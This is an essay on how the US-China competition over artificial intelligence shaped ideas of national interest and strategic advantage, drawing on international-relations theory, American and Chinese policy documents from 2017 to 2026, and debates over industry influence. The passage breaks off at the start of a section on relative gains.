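# Strategic advantage and the national interest in the competition over artificial intelligence

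## What "national interest" and "strategic advantage" mean

The competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest among companies and states to build the most capable AI systems, run them at scale and get other people to use them. As of December 2026, American and Chinese firms lead it. Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. The American firms OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the strongest ones, and the Chinese firms DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI trail them by months. Much of what the Chinese firms release is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model.

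All of these firms depend on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains and runs AI models. Compute is part of what the industry calls the AI stack, the layers that support an AI service: energy, chips, data centres, models and applications. American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent, according to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden. Everyone else has about a fifth, which is one reason why attention centres on these two countries. Kahl gave another reason in Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He thinks China is the only country with the military, economic, diplomatic and technological means to displace the United States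 as the world's most influential state.

American officials now call AI leadership a national interest and describe the competition over AI as a search for strategic advantage. Both phrases are much older than AI, and people have used them to mean quite different things.

### Three accounts of the national interest

In ordinary use, a national interest is whatever a state's government considers worth pursuing or defending for the country as a whole. A vital interest is one the government ranks so high that it says it would make great sacrifices, and even go to war, to protect it. These definitions leave open where the content of those interests comes from, and theorists disagree about that.

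The realist school of international relations defines the national interest as power. In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau (1978) assumed that statesmen "think and act in terms of interest defined as power" and argued that history supports this assumption. It is attractive partly because an observer then doesn't need a theory of motives, which he argued are hard to know and predict little. Neville Chamberlain's motives were good, as far as anyone can judge, but his appeasement of Hitler helped make the Second World War inevitable. Churchill's motives were narrower, but his policies were better. An interest in power persists when governments change, which is why American, British or Russian foreign policy can look continuous under very different leaders.

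On Morgenthau's account, AI leadership is a national interest so far as it gives a state control over others, and AI is only a new means of gaining that control. He deliberately left the details open, writing that the kind of interest that drives politics in a given period depends on the political and cultural context, and that power covers everything from physical violence to subtle psychological ties. This breadth makes it easy to fit AI into the theory, but it also means the theory doesn't establish whether a state gains more power from the best model, the most chips or the most robots.

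In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, Arnold Wolfers (1952) wrote that "national interest" implies putting the demands of the nation above those of individuals, groups within it and mankind. He thought the phrase had very little meaning beyond that, so anyone could use it as an attractive label for a policy they already favoured. He also observed that its meaning had changed. When the historian Charles Beard wrote *The Idea of National Interest* in the early New Deal years, the debate was over whether American foreign policy served the welfare of the whole country or the material interests of powerful groups within it. By 1952, during the Cold War, the phrase had become practically a synonym for national security. Supporters of the St. Lawrence Seaway, which was primarily an economic project, spoke mainly of its value for military defence. If AI has changed what Americans mean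 by their national interest, it would not be the first such change.

"Security" is ambiguous too. Wolfers defined it objectively as the absence of threats to values a nation has already acquired, and subjectively as the absence of fear that someone will attack them. A nation can have more or less security, but gaining more means giving up other things it values, and past a certain point the extra safety isn't worth the sacrifice. Seeking security through armed power can also be self-defeating, because other states cannot reliably tell whether that power is meant for defense or attack, so they arm in response and wipe out the gain. Wolfers called this the security dilemma, a term he took from the political scientist John Herz.

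Constructivists deny that states' interests are fixed in advance. In *National Interests in International Society* (1996), Martha Finnemore argued that states learn what to want from international organisations and norms. For example, from the 1950s on, governments all over the world set up national bodies to direct scientific research, even in countries where hardly any research was done. She traced the spread to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which had promoted the idea that a modern state needs such a body.

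Something similar may have happened with AI, with companies as the teachers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the industry has used the story of a race with China to press for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, described the method to the outlet: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is decent evidence that firms promoted the idea, but weaker evidence that they created the desire to compete, since great-power competition had returned to American strategy by 2017, well before the current AI boom. It also fits Beard's older suspicion at least as well as Finnemore's theory, because Beard had in mind firms that chase contracts in the name of the nation.

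### Telling an end from a means

Wolfers noted that security can be a means to other goals as well as an end in itself, and that when it is a means, people can judge it by how well it serves those goals. Americans supported armaments, he pointed out, largely because they thought a secure country would protect individual liberty. The same distinction can help show whether competition over AI has changed a country's national interest. A government that seeks AI leadership only as a means to safety and wealth is serving the same interest in a new way. The interest has changed if the government seeks leadership even when this makes the country less safe or less wealthy, because leadership has then become an end in itself.

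Kahl treats leadership in AI as a means to security, prosperity, a way of life and control over the country's own destiny, which he called "bread and butter national interests that all countries have" in the Carnegie interview. The interviewer, Christopher Chivvis, then pressed him on whether anything bigger was at stake than keeping an advantage in AI. Kahl began by saying he sees wide agreement that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity, raises productivity across many sectors once they reorganise around it. On that view, a lead in AI would matter for what it makes possible in other sectors.

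A short-term loss proves nothing under this test if the government expects a larger gain later. A large defence budget, for example, doesn't show that a state has stopped caring about wealth. Speeches are also weak evidence. Morgenthau advised inferring statesmen's aims from their actions and the foreseeable consequences of those actions. The informative cases are those in which pursuing leadership conflicts with safety or wealth.

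A chip sale shows how hard it is to test the claim that leadership in AI has become an end in itself. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its second most powerful AI chip, the H200, to approved customers in China. The sale would bring in money but also strengthen the main rival. A government that wanted the lead for its own sake would more likely have kept the chips at home, so the decision would seem to count against the claim if officials thought the sale put the lead at risk. As Kahl describes the reasoning, however, the administration believed it could earn the revenue and entrench American standards without endangering the country's edge in innovation. If so, the decision does not show how much of the lead officials would have given up for money.

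Safety is a harder case. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* (2025), warn that both sides are tempted to cut corners on safety in the rush to compete. A government that knowingly accepts a higher chance of catastrophe to stay ahead appears to put leadership before safety. Its officials would answer that falling behind is even more dangerous. If they sincerely believe this, they are still treating leadership as a means, but their choice depends on a factual belief that may be wrong.

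Means can also become ends without anyone deciding so. In Wolfers's example, a state acquires bases and security zones to protect things it already values, then comes to value the bases themselves and has to protect them too. Nothing in this logic stops the process short of world domination. A government could similarly guard a lead in chips at first for the sake of its armed forces and later out of habit.

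### Advantage over whom, in what, and for how long

A strategic advantage is a superiority over a particular rival that lasts long enough, and can be used widely enough, to change what each side can obtain from the other. Anyone who claims that a country has one should say who the rival is, what the country leads in, how large the lead is, how long it will last, and what it can be used for.

Strategic advantage in AI usually means an advantage over China. But Ferguson (2026), a working paper by the historian Niall Ferguson, describes two AI races that hardly anyone controls, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The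 AI Balance of Power*. An American lead is therefore mostly a lead by a few American firms over a few Chinese ones. Those American firms are also competing with each other, and the government cannot automatically use what they have.

The question "in what" has drawn the most argument. Kahl and Jim Mitre first made their case in Foreign Affairs, in an essay called *The Real AI Race*, and then summarised it themselves. They count five separate contests:

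- The race to innovate, which most people have in mind when they talk about "the AI race". Its prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could outthink the smartest humans. The United States has a narrow lead.
- The race to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies. American agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while the Chinese state requires civilian firms to share technology with the military.
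- The race to bring AI into the economy. American companies excel in software, but China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has begun running "dark factories" around the clock without human workers.
- The race to supply the rest of the world. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, defined winning as 80 per cent of the world using American technology. American investment goes mainly to wealthy partners, and China offers poorer countries subsidised, "good enough" systems.
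- The race to the bottom, in which competitors neglect safety. Kahl and Mitre include it as a race to avoid.

In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Kahl divides the competition into four domains: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries adopt, and building AI into physical things such as robots, vehicles and weapons. He argues that a lead in one domain does not automatically carry over to the others. He thinks the most likely outcome is an "asymmetric" bipolarity, with American firms ahead in the most advanced AI services and Chinese firms ahead in spreading cheaper technology abroad and building AI into machines and factories.

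Kahl argues against the idea that the competition has a single finish line. Graylin also disputes this view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. As Graylin describes it, the United States and China are racing for AGI, whoever gets there first wins a permanent strategic advantage, and the only rational policy is therefore to go as fast as possible at home while denying China chips and technology. Many others reject this view too. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, sees no clear end point and no prize for finishing first, and prefers to talk about winning "the AI future". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest is not a race and is not worth running.

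The disagreement is over whether a lead at the frontier produces leads elsewhere. So far it has not done so reliably. American firms have had the best models for years, yet China has pulled ahead in industrial robots. Kahl's argument therefore describes 2026 well, but it is weaker as a forecast because this record comes from models short of AGI. If a future model could design chips, organise factories and speed up work on its own successor, Kahl's domains would start to merge and there might be a finish line after all. The model's holder would then have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate all rivals and keep them from recovering.

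The size of a lead depends on what is measured. Kahl told Chivvis in November 2025 that the best Chinese models were probably six months behind the American ones, and that the gap in chips was probably years, with the best Chinese-made chips 60 to 70 per cent as good as those Nvidia was making in 2022. The size also depends on the task, and a lead that is large on a hard benchmark can be close to nothing in office work. A couple of months later, Kahl judged that the difference between the two countries' best models was already marginal for drafting text, translating or writing routine code.

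Kahl said that a year or two earlier he would have put the gap in models at one or two years, so it had shrunk quickly. But even a small lead can last a long time. If American firms stay six months ahead by releasing something better every six months, they keep the lead indefinitely, though at any given moment they have only six months to do something their rival cannot.

The holder of an advantage must also be able to use it. Germany's early radar sets were more advanced than Britain's, but they did not help its air defence. The German navy, which had begun the work, told the air force nothing about it, and nobody connected the radar units to the fighter units. Two days after Britain declared war in 1939, German radar picked up British bombers on their way in, but no fighters went up to meet them. Britain built its less advanced equipment into a working air defence system.

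### Which assets are strategic

The radar story comes from *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020), a careful attempt to explain what the word "strategic" adds when officials apply it to a technology. The label brings money and attention from the top of government, so it matters which technologies get it. Ding and Dafoe think the common definition of a strategic asset, as one that is useful in war, is too crude. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can build or buy it so easily that heads of government don't need to think about it.

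They propose a formula instead:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is an asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party making the decision. Externalities matter here because they lead firms and individual branches of the military to do too little or too much of something the country as a whole cares about. Nationalization here means how far the externality benefits or harms one nation relative to its rivals, not state ownership. How strategic an asset is depends on the product of these three factors, so an asset with almost none of one isn't strategic, however much it has of the other two.

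Ding and Dafoe identify three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic. Under the cumulative logic, economies of scale, first-mover advantages or skills that come only with practice create high barriers that protect established producers. Chinese aircraft-engine makers still lag behind the leaders despite state support, because research is expensive and the learning curve is steep. Under the infrastructure logic, an asset produces benefits across the economy or the military that its developer cannot charge for, as American railways did in the nineteenth century. Under the dependency logic, a few suppliers control something that has no good substitute, so an adversary can cut it off. Before the First World War, Germany bought nitrates for explosives from Chile, which produced almost 80 per cent of the world's supply. The British blockade then cut off those imports.

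Their examples show how an asset can fail at each step:

| Logic | Important, but little externality | Important externality, but rivals share it | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, the 35-nation fusion project | Aircraft engines |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits |

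Ding and Dafoe call an asset "strategic" if it needs more attention from the top of government than it would otherwise get. They note that even nuclear weapons may score low on their formula, if states have already taken all the externalities into account. Being strategic in this sense differs from giving the owner an advantage over others, since a country can be far ahead in an asset that needs no further help.

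Ding and Dafoe also applied the framework to historical cases. In 1986 the United States declared the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and elsewhere. Many of those tools were standard products that several countries made, and the limits held back new European suppliers who would have reduced American dependence on Japan. Meanwhile, officials overlooked rayon until 1988, when the clothing firm Avtex announced that it would close and the Pentagon found out that Avtex was the only source of the rayon fibre it needed for missiles and rockets. Ding and Dafoe do not claim that these cases prove their theory, since too much else affects a country's wealth and power. But the cases do show officials making the kinds of error that the framework would help to catch.

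A frontier model is probably the hardest asset in the AI competition to classify. Its importance is high. Ding and Dafoe, writing before chatbots became a mass product, thought the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI, because the benefits would spread so widely and over so many years that private investors would struggle to capture them. Investors have since put in so much money that underinvestment looks less likely, although firms may still spend too little on measures such as guarding a model against theft, where the country bears part of the loss. A frontier model rates lowest on nationalization, because Chinese developers match American models within months and people in other countries can download an open-weight model on the day of its release. A frontier model is strategic mainly to the extent that a country can keep its benefits at home or get more out of it than others do.

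There is much less doubt about AI chips, because all three logics apply to them. Few firms have the capital and years of experience that chipmaking takes, better chips improve everything from robots to radar, and a small group of factories makes the most advanced ones. The rivalry is also real, as the gap between Chinese and American chips shows. But the logics can conflict. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms held around half the world market for chipmaking machines. If Washington stops those firms from selling to China, it uses China's dependence as leverage, but it may also hand the sales to Japanese and European competitors, who then gain the revenue and experience that kept the Americans ahead.

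A consumer chatbot ranks lowest. It is useful, but people can switch chatbots for everyday tasks with little loss, so being cut off from one would hurt about as much as losing one supplier of wheat. There may be some cumulative effect if more users provide more data and that data improves the product, a loop Ding and Dafoe saw in Facebook and Amazon. The stronger reason for a government to care is Kahl's worry that Chinese models will carry the Communist Party's values into the information that people abroad see, with effects on surveillance, censorship and propaganda. This is an externality because someone choosing a free chatbot has no reason to consider it, and it sets the two countries against each other. How much it matters depends on how many people come to rely on the same few products.

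## How staying ahead in AI became a declared national interest

American presidents wanted the country to lead in AI well before chatbots made the technology famous. Donald Trump signed an executive order titled *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019, and the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, still lists it. From 2022 onwards, officials changed how large a lead they said the country needed and how high they ranked it among the nation's interests.

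### The end of the "sliding scale"

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced the first change in a September 2022 speech on technology policy. Export controls, the rules on what firms may sell abroad, had worked on what he called a "sliding scale". The United States tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, so as American products got better, China could buy better ones too. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, argued that this no longer suited the times and that in certain foundational technologies "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

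His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, not AI as a whole. Elsewhere in the speech, he grouped AI with microelectronics and quantum information systems as one of three families of technology in which he called leadership "a national security imperative". The other two were biotechnology and clean energy. But the new rule also affected AI, because frontier models run on advanced chips. Three weeks later, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the best AI chips and the machines for making them.

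A country can reach a lead of two generations, and after that a rival's progress does it no harm as long as its own keeps pace. A lead "as large as possible" has no such stopping point, and Sullivan did not say when the sacrifices needed to extend it would outweigh the benefits. He still treated the lead as a means to other ends. He counted computing among the "force multipliers" because it feeds into weapons, scientific discovery and economic growth.

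The new ambition grew partly because officials had found that export controls could hold a rival back. The United States and its allies had cut Russia off from much of their technology after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Sullivan claimed that Russia was now putting chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could harm an adversary and wear down its forces over time, as well as keep technology out of its hands.

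Two years later Biden issued the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first such memorandum on AI. He told agencies that the country must lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", use AI for national security with safeguards, and build an international framework for governing it. He argued that leadership would help security by producing useful military and intelligence applications, economic growth and protection against surprise. To succeed, he said, the United States would have to be preeminent in technology and also lead in "developing effective global norms", which a country can fail to do even if it is far ahead technically.

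On the same day, Lael Brainard, Biden's national economic adviser, described keeping the lead in the most advanced models as "vital for our national security" (Brainard, 2024, *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*). She used the word "vital" a year before Trump's officials put AI on a list of vital interests, but she applied it only to frontier models and only as a means to security.

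### From leadership to dominance

Trump set a new AI policy within days of returning to office in January 2025. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), commits the government to keeping and extending what Trump calls "America's global AI dominance", so that people can flourish, the economy can compete and the country stays secure. Like Biden's policy, it links a position in AI to the benefits that position should bring. But the aim is now "dominance" rather than leadership in safe AI, and Trump treats safeguards, which Biden had counted as part of leading, as possible obstacles. He revoked Biden's main order on AI safety and told officials to find and undo anything based on it that stood in the way of the new policy.

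Trump also asked for a plan, which the White House published in July as *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). His statement at the front says that achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is "a national security imperative", the same phrase Sullivan had used about leadership. In the introduction, the officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio describe a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits. "Just like we won the space race", they write, America and its allies must win this one.

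The details of the plan fit poorly with the idea of a race. It says the bottleneck is often slow adoption, especially in big organisations and in sectors like health care, rather than a shortage of good models. It proposes test zones where firms can try AI under lighter rules, training for workers and a stronger electricity grid. The official web summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, says that "it is the uses of technology that create economic growth", and a country can grow in that way without others falling behind. But the summary also calls for turning the present American lead in data centres, chips and models into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation, an aim that depends on America's position relative to other countries.

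In November 2025 the administration ranked AI formally. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) contains a list of five "core, vital national interests":

- a stable Western Hemisphere, free of hostile foreign incursion or ownership of key assets
- an end to the damage foreigners do to the American economy, with open sea lanes in the Indo-Pacific and secure supply chains
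- a free and secure Europe that has regained its confidence
- a Middle East that no adversary dominates
- American technology and standards, "particularly in AI, biotech, and quantum computing", that "drive the world forward"

The last of the five interests, technology, concerns what people in other countries choose to buy, build on and imitate. The other four concern regions, sea lanes and supplies that a hostile power could seize or cut off. A "vital" interest is usually one a country would fight for, but the administration doesn't offer to fight over AI standards. It says only that the country neglects these five interests at its peril. Even Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, matters to the administration "mostly" for its location and only "partly" for its semiconductors. AI is now named as a vital interest, but nobody has said what the United States would risk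 to defend it.

The National Security Strategy also rejects "the ill-fated concept of global domination" for the United States, four months after the same administration announced a race for global dominance in AI. The two positions can be consistent, because the strategy uses "domination" to mean trying to run the whole world's affairs, and a country can lead a market without doing that. It blames that attempt on the foreign policy elites of the years after the Cold War. Still, a government whose hospitals and ministries ran on American chips and models might see little difference. The strategy adds that the United States must prevent others from dominating globally. It also treats technological and economic preeminence as a means to peace, calling it "the surest way" to deter a large war.

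The wording changed again in December. In the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order aimed at state laws on AI, Trump declared that leadership in AI will promote national and economic security "and dominance across many domains". In January dominance had been a means to security and prosperity, but here it was listed with security as one of the goals of leadership. This is the clearest case in these texts of superiority appearing as a goal in its own right, though a single clause in an order about something else is weak evidence.

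The statements of 2026 were shorter and blunter. In June Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with his own, NSPM-11, which Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. Later that month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Quaggin, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, 2026). Trump then told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", as Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) reported in July. By September he had shortened this to "whoever wins AI wins".

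That slogan leaves out what the winner gets. Trump used it while playing down calls to check AI development. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he worried about ceding the edge to China and thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. If he is right, leadership produces safety, and there is no trade-off between them. He gave no specifics on what regulation he would accept. Two weeks later, after a White House summit with technology executives, he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The government adopted, for the whole field, the industry's term for a hypothetical machine far cleverer than people.

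### What Washington gave up for the lead, and what it didn't

Trump has used stronger language than Sullivan but has been less strict about chip exports. He approved the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China while withholding the company's best chip, a policy very close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned.

Immigration is a better test of the commitment to staying ahead in AI, because here that goal conflicted with something else the Trump administration wanted. Sullivan had called America's pull on the world's best scientists an advantage that was "ours to lose". Biden's memorandum made admitting more foreigners skilled in AI a national security priority, on the ground that immigrants had built much of the American AI industry. Trump's strategists listed ending mass migration first among their priorities and warned against opening the labour market "in the name of finding 'global talent'".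 In September 2025 Trump had imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas, which many engineers use to enter the country.

A government that put AI leadership above everything else would have made an exception for these people. The Trump administration might argue that it gave up nothing because Americans can do the work just as well, but Biden's officials disagreed, as do many of the firms that hire in the industry. Trump's officials probably care a lot about leading in AI but care more about controlling the border.

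The administration has been most willing to give up caution to stay ahead in AI. It has revoked Biden's safety order, replaced his memorandum and opposed state regulation, none of which required it to sacrifice anything else it cared about. These actions are weaker evidence of how much it values staying ahead than the immigration case, since officials who saw little danger in AI would have cut the same rules even without a rival.

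### What Beijing has declared

Five years before Sullivan's speech, China said it wanted to lead the world in AI. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. Under the plan, China would keep up with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. By then the core AI industry was to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and told officials to build a first-mover advantage.

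The plan's aims were largely domestic. The Chinese government wanted AI to give a slowing economy a new source of growth, help care for an ageing population, improve public services, strengthen national defence and help the state maintain "social stability", which in practice includes surveillance. Like the American government, it presented leadership in AI as a means to other goals, but one of those goals, tighter control of Chinese society, has no equivalent in the American texts.

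In its October 2025 recommendations for the fifteenth five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee shifted its emphasis towards self-reliance and the use of AI. It called for extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in a list of core technologies that begins with integrated circuits. It also wanted China to lead in industrial applications of AI, through a programme called AI Plus that spreads the technology across the economy. The recommendations are competitive, but they contain little about being the first to build a machine as intelligent as a person.

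China's foreign ministry talks about AI quite differently. On 5 June 2026, the day Trump signed NSPM-11, spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI should not be owned by major countries, "still less dominated by contest and ...". Global Times, the Communist Party's English-language tabloid, carried her remarks in *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). She called AI a new frontier for all humanity and pointed to China's proposals for global governance, including a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

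The plans are better evidence of Chinese aims than the press conference. Mao was answering Western press coverage, in front of foreigners, and no Chinese ministry has to act on what she said. The plans set officials' priorities for money and effort. A country that is behind in AI also has good reason to want it open to everyone, because it would gain access to what the leader has. In rare earths, where China leads, Beijing has used export restrictions freely.

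Chinese firms do give away the weights of strong models, which fits her words. But *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that releases such as DeepSeek-R1 also serve Chinese interests, because they shape technical standards and reduce reliance on American technology. Its author, Max Scott, is a former American diplomat who later worked on responsible AI at Microsoft. Either generosity or strategy could lead to the same release, so the practice doesn't show which one motivates Beijing.

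### How much a real threat explains

The simplest explanation of the American shift is that officials were responding to a more dangerous China. The order of events fits, since Beijing published its goal in 2017, Trump signed his first AI order in 2019, and Sullivan dropped the sliding scale in 2022. It would also explain why two administrations that agree on little else agree on this. Trump threw out Biden's safety order and memorandum but kept the belief that falling behind China would be a disaster. The American lead in models has also shrunk, and people tend to worry more about a lead they are losing.

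The Hill, a Washington newspaper, reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or the importance of winning it. One person it quoted, from the investment firm Wedbush Securities, called the contest "an AI arms race". Investors in AI aren't entirely outside observers, but many people with no financial stake in it hold the same view.

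Fear of Chinese weapons explains why the United States would want to be ahead in AI much better than it explains what officials did. It is a reason to guard chips, protect model weights from theft and get new models to the armed forces quickly, but not an obvious reason to withhold federal money from American states that regulate AI, as the Action Plan proposes, or to insist that allies build on American technology when they might build their own.

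The threat is also partly a response to American policy. In making AI a priority in 2017, the State Council observed that the major developed countries were already treating it as central to their competitiveness and security. In his 2024 memorandum, Biden warned that competitors had "identified AI as a top strategic priority" and might soon outspend American developers. Each government gave the other's efforts as a reason for its own, as happens in a security dilemma. China had heavily subsidized chipmaking since 2014, so the chip controls of 2022 didn't create Beijing's resolve to make its own chips, though they probably strengthened it.

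### Borrowed races

Another explanation is that officials see AI through past contests. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio invoked the space race, and Trump compared the Genesis Mission, his programme to speed up science with AI, to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. In 2022, Sullivan had compared Congress's $52 billion for semiconductors to the same project to show how large the sum was. Such analogies imply that the AI competition has features it lacks, above all a finish line and a winner.

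Critics have disputed the comparison with the space race. Scott writes that reaching orbit and landing on the moon were milestones everyone could see, while AI improves continuously and nobody agrees on what would count as AGI. The space race mostly affected aerospace and telecommunications, but AI is likely to affect nearly every sector. He also notes that the space race produced the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which called the exploration of space "the province of all mankind", and that people who invoke the race tend to leave this out.

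Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* questions whether victories in earlier technological races were worth much. The Soviet Union put the first person in space and the United States put the first on the moon, but both then gave up on sending people further for decades. Germany surrendered before the atomic bomb was ready, and the nuclear race that followed was a long and very expensive stalemate. Axios concludes that the AI race is "more a convenient fiction" than a conflict whose outcome matters. This goes too far, because the nuclear stalemate mattered enormously to the United States and the Soviet Union, and neither would have been indifferent to lacking a bomb. The history supports only the narrower claim that being first rarely settled anything for long.

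The Action Plan invokes the space race in its introduction, where it helps to rally readers, but the analogy has little visible effect on the plan's measures. Much of the plan deals with matters such as hospitals, electricians and test zones. If officials really believed in a finish line, one would expect them to worry little about these and put everything into the most capable models.

The theory that a few technologies decide a country's success in everything else probably had more influence. Sullivan based his case for the largest possible lead on it. He gave the speech at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and he opened by congratulating it on a new report. In that report SCSP warned that losing the technology competition would transform Americans' daily lives "in ways that will be impossible to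 ignore", and judged that defeat was plausible. Schmidt had earlier chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and where Sullivan had spoken the year before. These connections show how the theory passed from technologists to the White House. They also make it hard to separate ideas from interests, since Schmidt had spent his career in the industry that stood to benefit.

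### Who gains from the race

Technology companies have cited competition with China to argue for almost anything they want from Washington. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for tighter controls on chip exports and described DeepSeek as "beholden to an authoritarian government". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief of global affairs, said that the winner of the competition would be "building the AI rails for the world". Axios quotes both to support its claim that the "beat China" message came largely from inside the industry.

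In November 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told the *Financial Times* that China was going to win the AI race. A Chinese expert quoted by the *Global Times* took this as pressure on Washington to relax its chip controls. Trump approved the H200 sale a month later, though it is impossible to say how much Huang's remark influenced the decision. Huang and Amodei both cited competition with China to argue for opposite policies. Each man's policy suited his own company, since Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic, which buys them, competes with Chinese developers who can't get enough.

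OpenAI used this argument to ask for specific policies. When the White House asked the public for ideas for its Action Plan, the company requested relief from state AI laws and the right to train models on copyrighted work. It warned that if Chinese developers had free use of data and American ones didn't, "the race for AI is effectively over". It got some of what it asked for. The Action Plan steers federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules, and Trump's December order went further, but the plan leaves out copyright.

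The White House had more than 10,000 responses to draw on, and CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, an analysis from Georgetown University, finds many of their recommendations in the plan. This overlap reflects ordinary consultation as much as capture by industry. Companies welcomed the plan in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of endorsements. The head of the software firm Box praises the "mission to win the AI race" and the removal of roadblocks, while the Business Roundtable, which represents large American companies, highlights permits and infrastructure.

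Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, has made the fullest case against this rhetoric. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build AGI, that the story of such a race has helped American companies that want to avoid regulation, and that it could bring about the race it describes. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave had already warned that talk of a race can make people cut corners on safety and refuse to cooperate, even when nobody is racing yet.

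The race to AGI between the American and Chinese governments is partly an American invention, since China's official plans focus on industry, self-reliance and application. But some Chinese companies do have that ambition. DeepSeek's founder has said openly that his firm is after AGI, and the head of Alibaba has named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The broader competition is also real, and the State Council wrote about first-mover advantage and world leadership long before OpenAI had a product to protect.

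A claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, so explaining a belief by who profits from it doesn't show whether it is correct. That takes evidence the company didn't produce, and in this case China's 2017 AI plan is some of the best available.

Lobbying by the companies that now dominate the AI debate can't have started the shift, because they had little weight in Washington when Sullivan announced the new aim, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schmidt's circle more plausibly had a part in it. But the companies could influence what the aim meant once it existed. In 2024 leading in AI still meant safety tests and global norms, but by the middle of 2025 it meant faster permits and fewer rules, which is close to what much of the industry had requested.

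People who want more regulation face the same accusation. Anthropic has long supported outside testing of frontier models, and in October 2025 Sacks accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which firms get rules written in their own favour, such as rules that a rich company can afford to follow and a start-up can't. Anthropic could gain from such rules, just as Nvidia gains from chip sales. But whether outside testing is a good idea depends on how dangerous the models are, not on Anthropic's motives.

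Data centres raise again Charles Beard's question from the 1930s about whose interests the national interest serves. The Action Plan calls for the country to "Build, Baby, Build!", but people who live near a data centre bear the noise and may face higher electricity bills, while much of the profit goes to a few companies. In his July interview with CNBC, reported by Prokerala, Trump said that the country needs to double its electricity supply for AI and that he lets the companies build their own power plants. That may help with the bills, but a gas-fired plant beside a data centre would still pollute the air nearby.

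## Relative gains: why a state may prefer being ahead to being better off

A government cares about absolute gains when it considers only how much better off its own country becomes, and about relative gains when it compares that improvement with a rival's. Anyone who thinks the competition over AI has turned states toward outdoing their rivals is claiming that states now care more about relative gains than they used to.

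In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz gave the standard reason why states worry about relative gains. No world government protects states from one another, so a state that feels insecure has to ask "Who will gain more?" as well as whether a deal benefits both sides, because its partner could use a larger share of the gains to damage or destroy it later. In Waltz's account, governments turn down profitable deals because they fear what a stronger rival would do, not because they enjoy being ahead.

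### Grieco's formula

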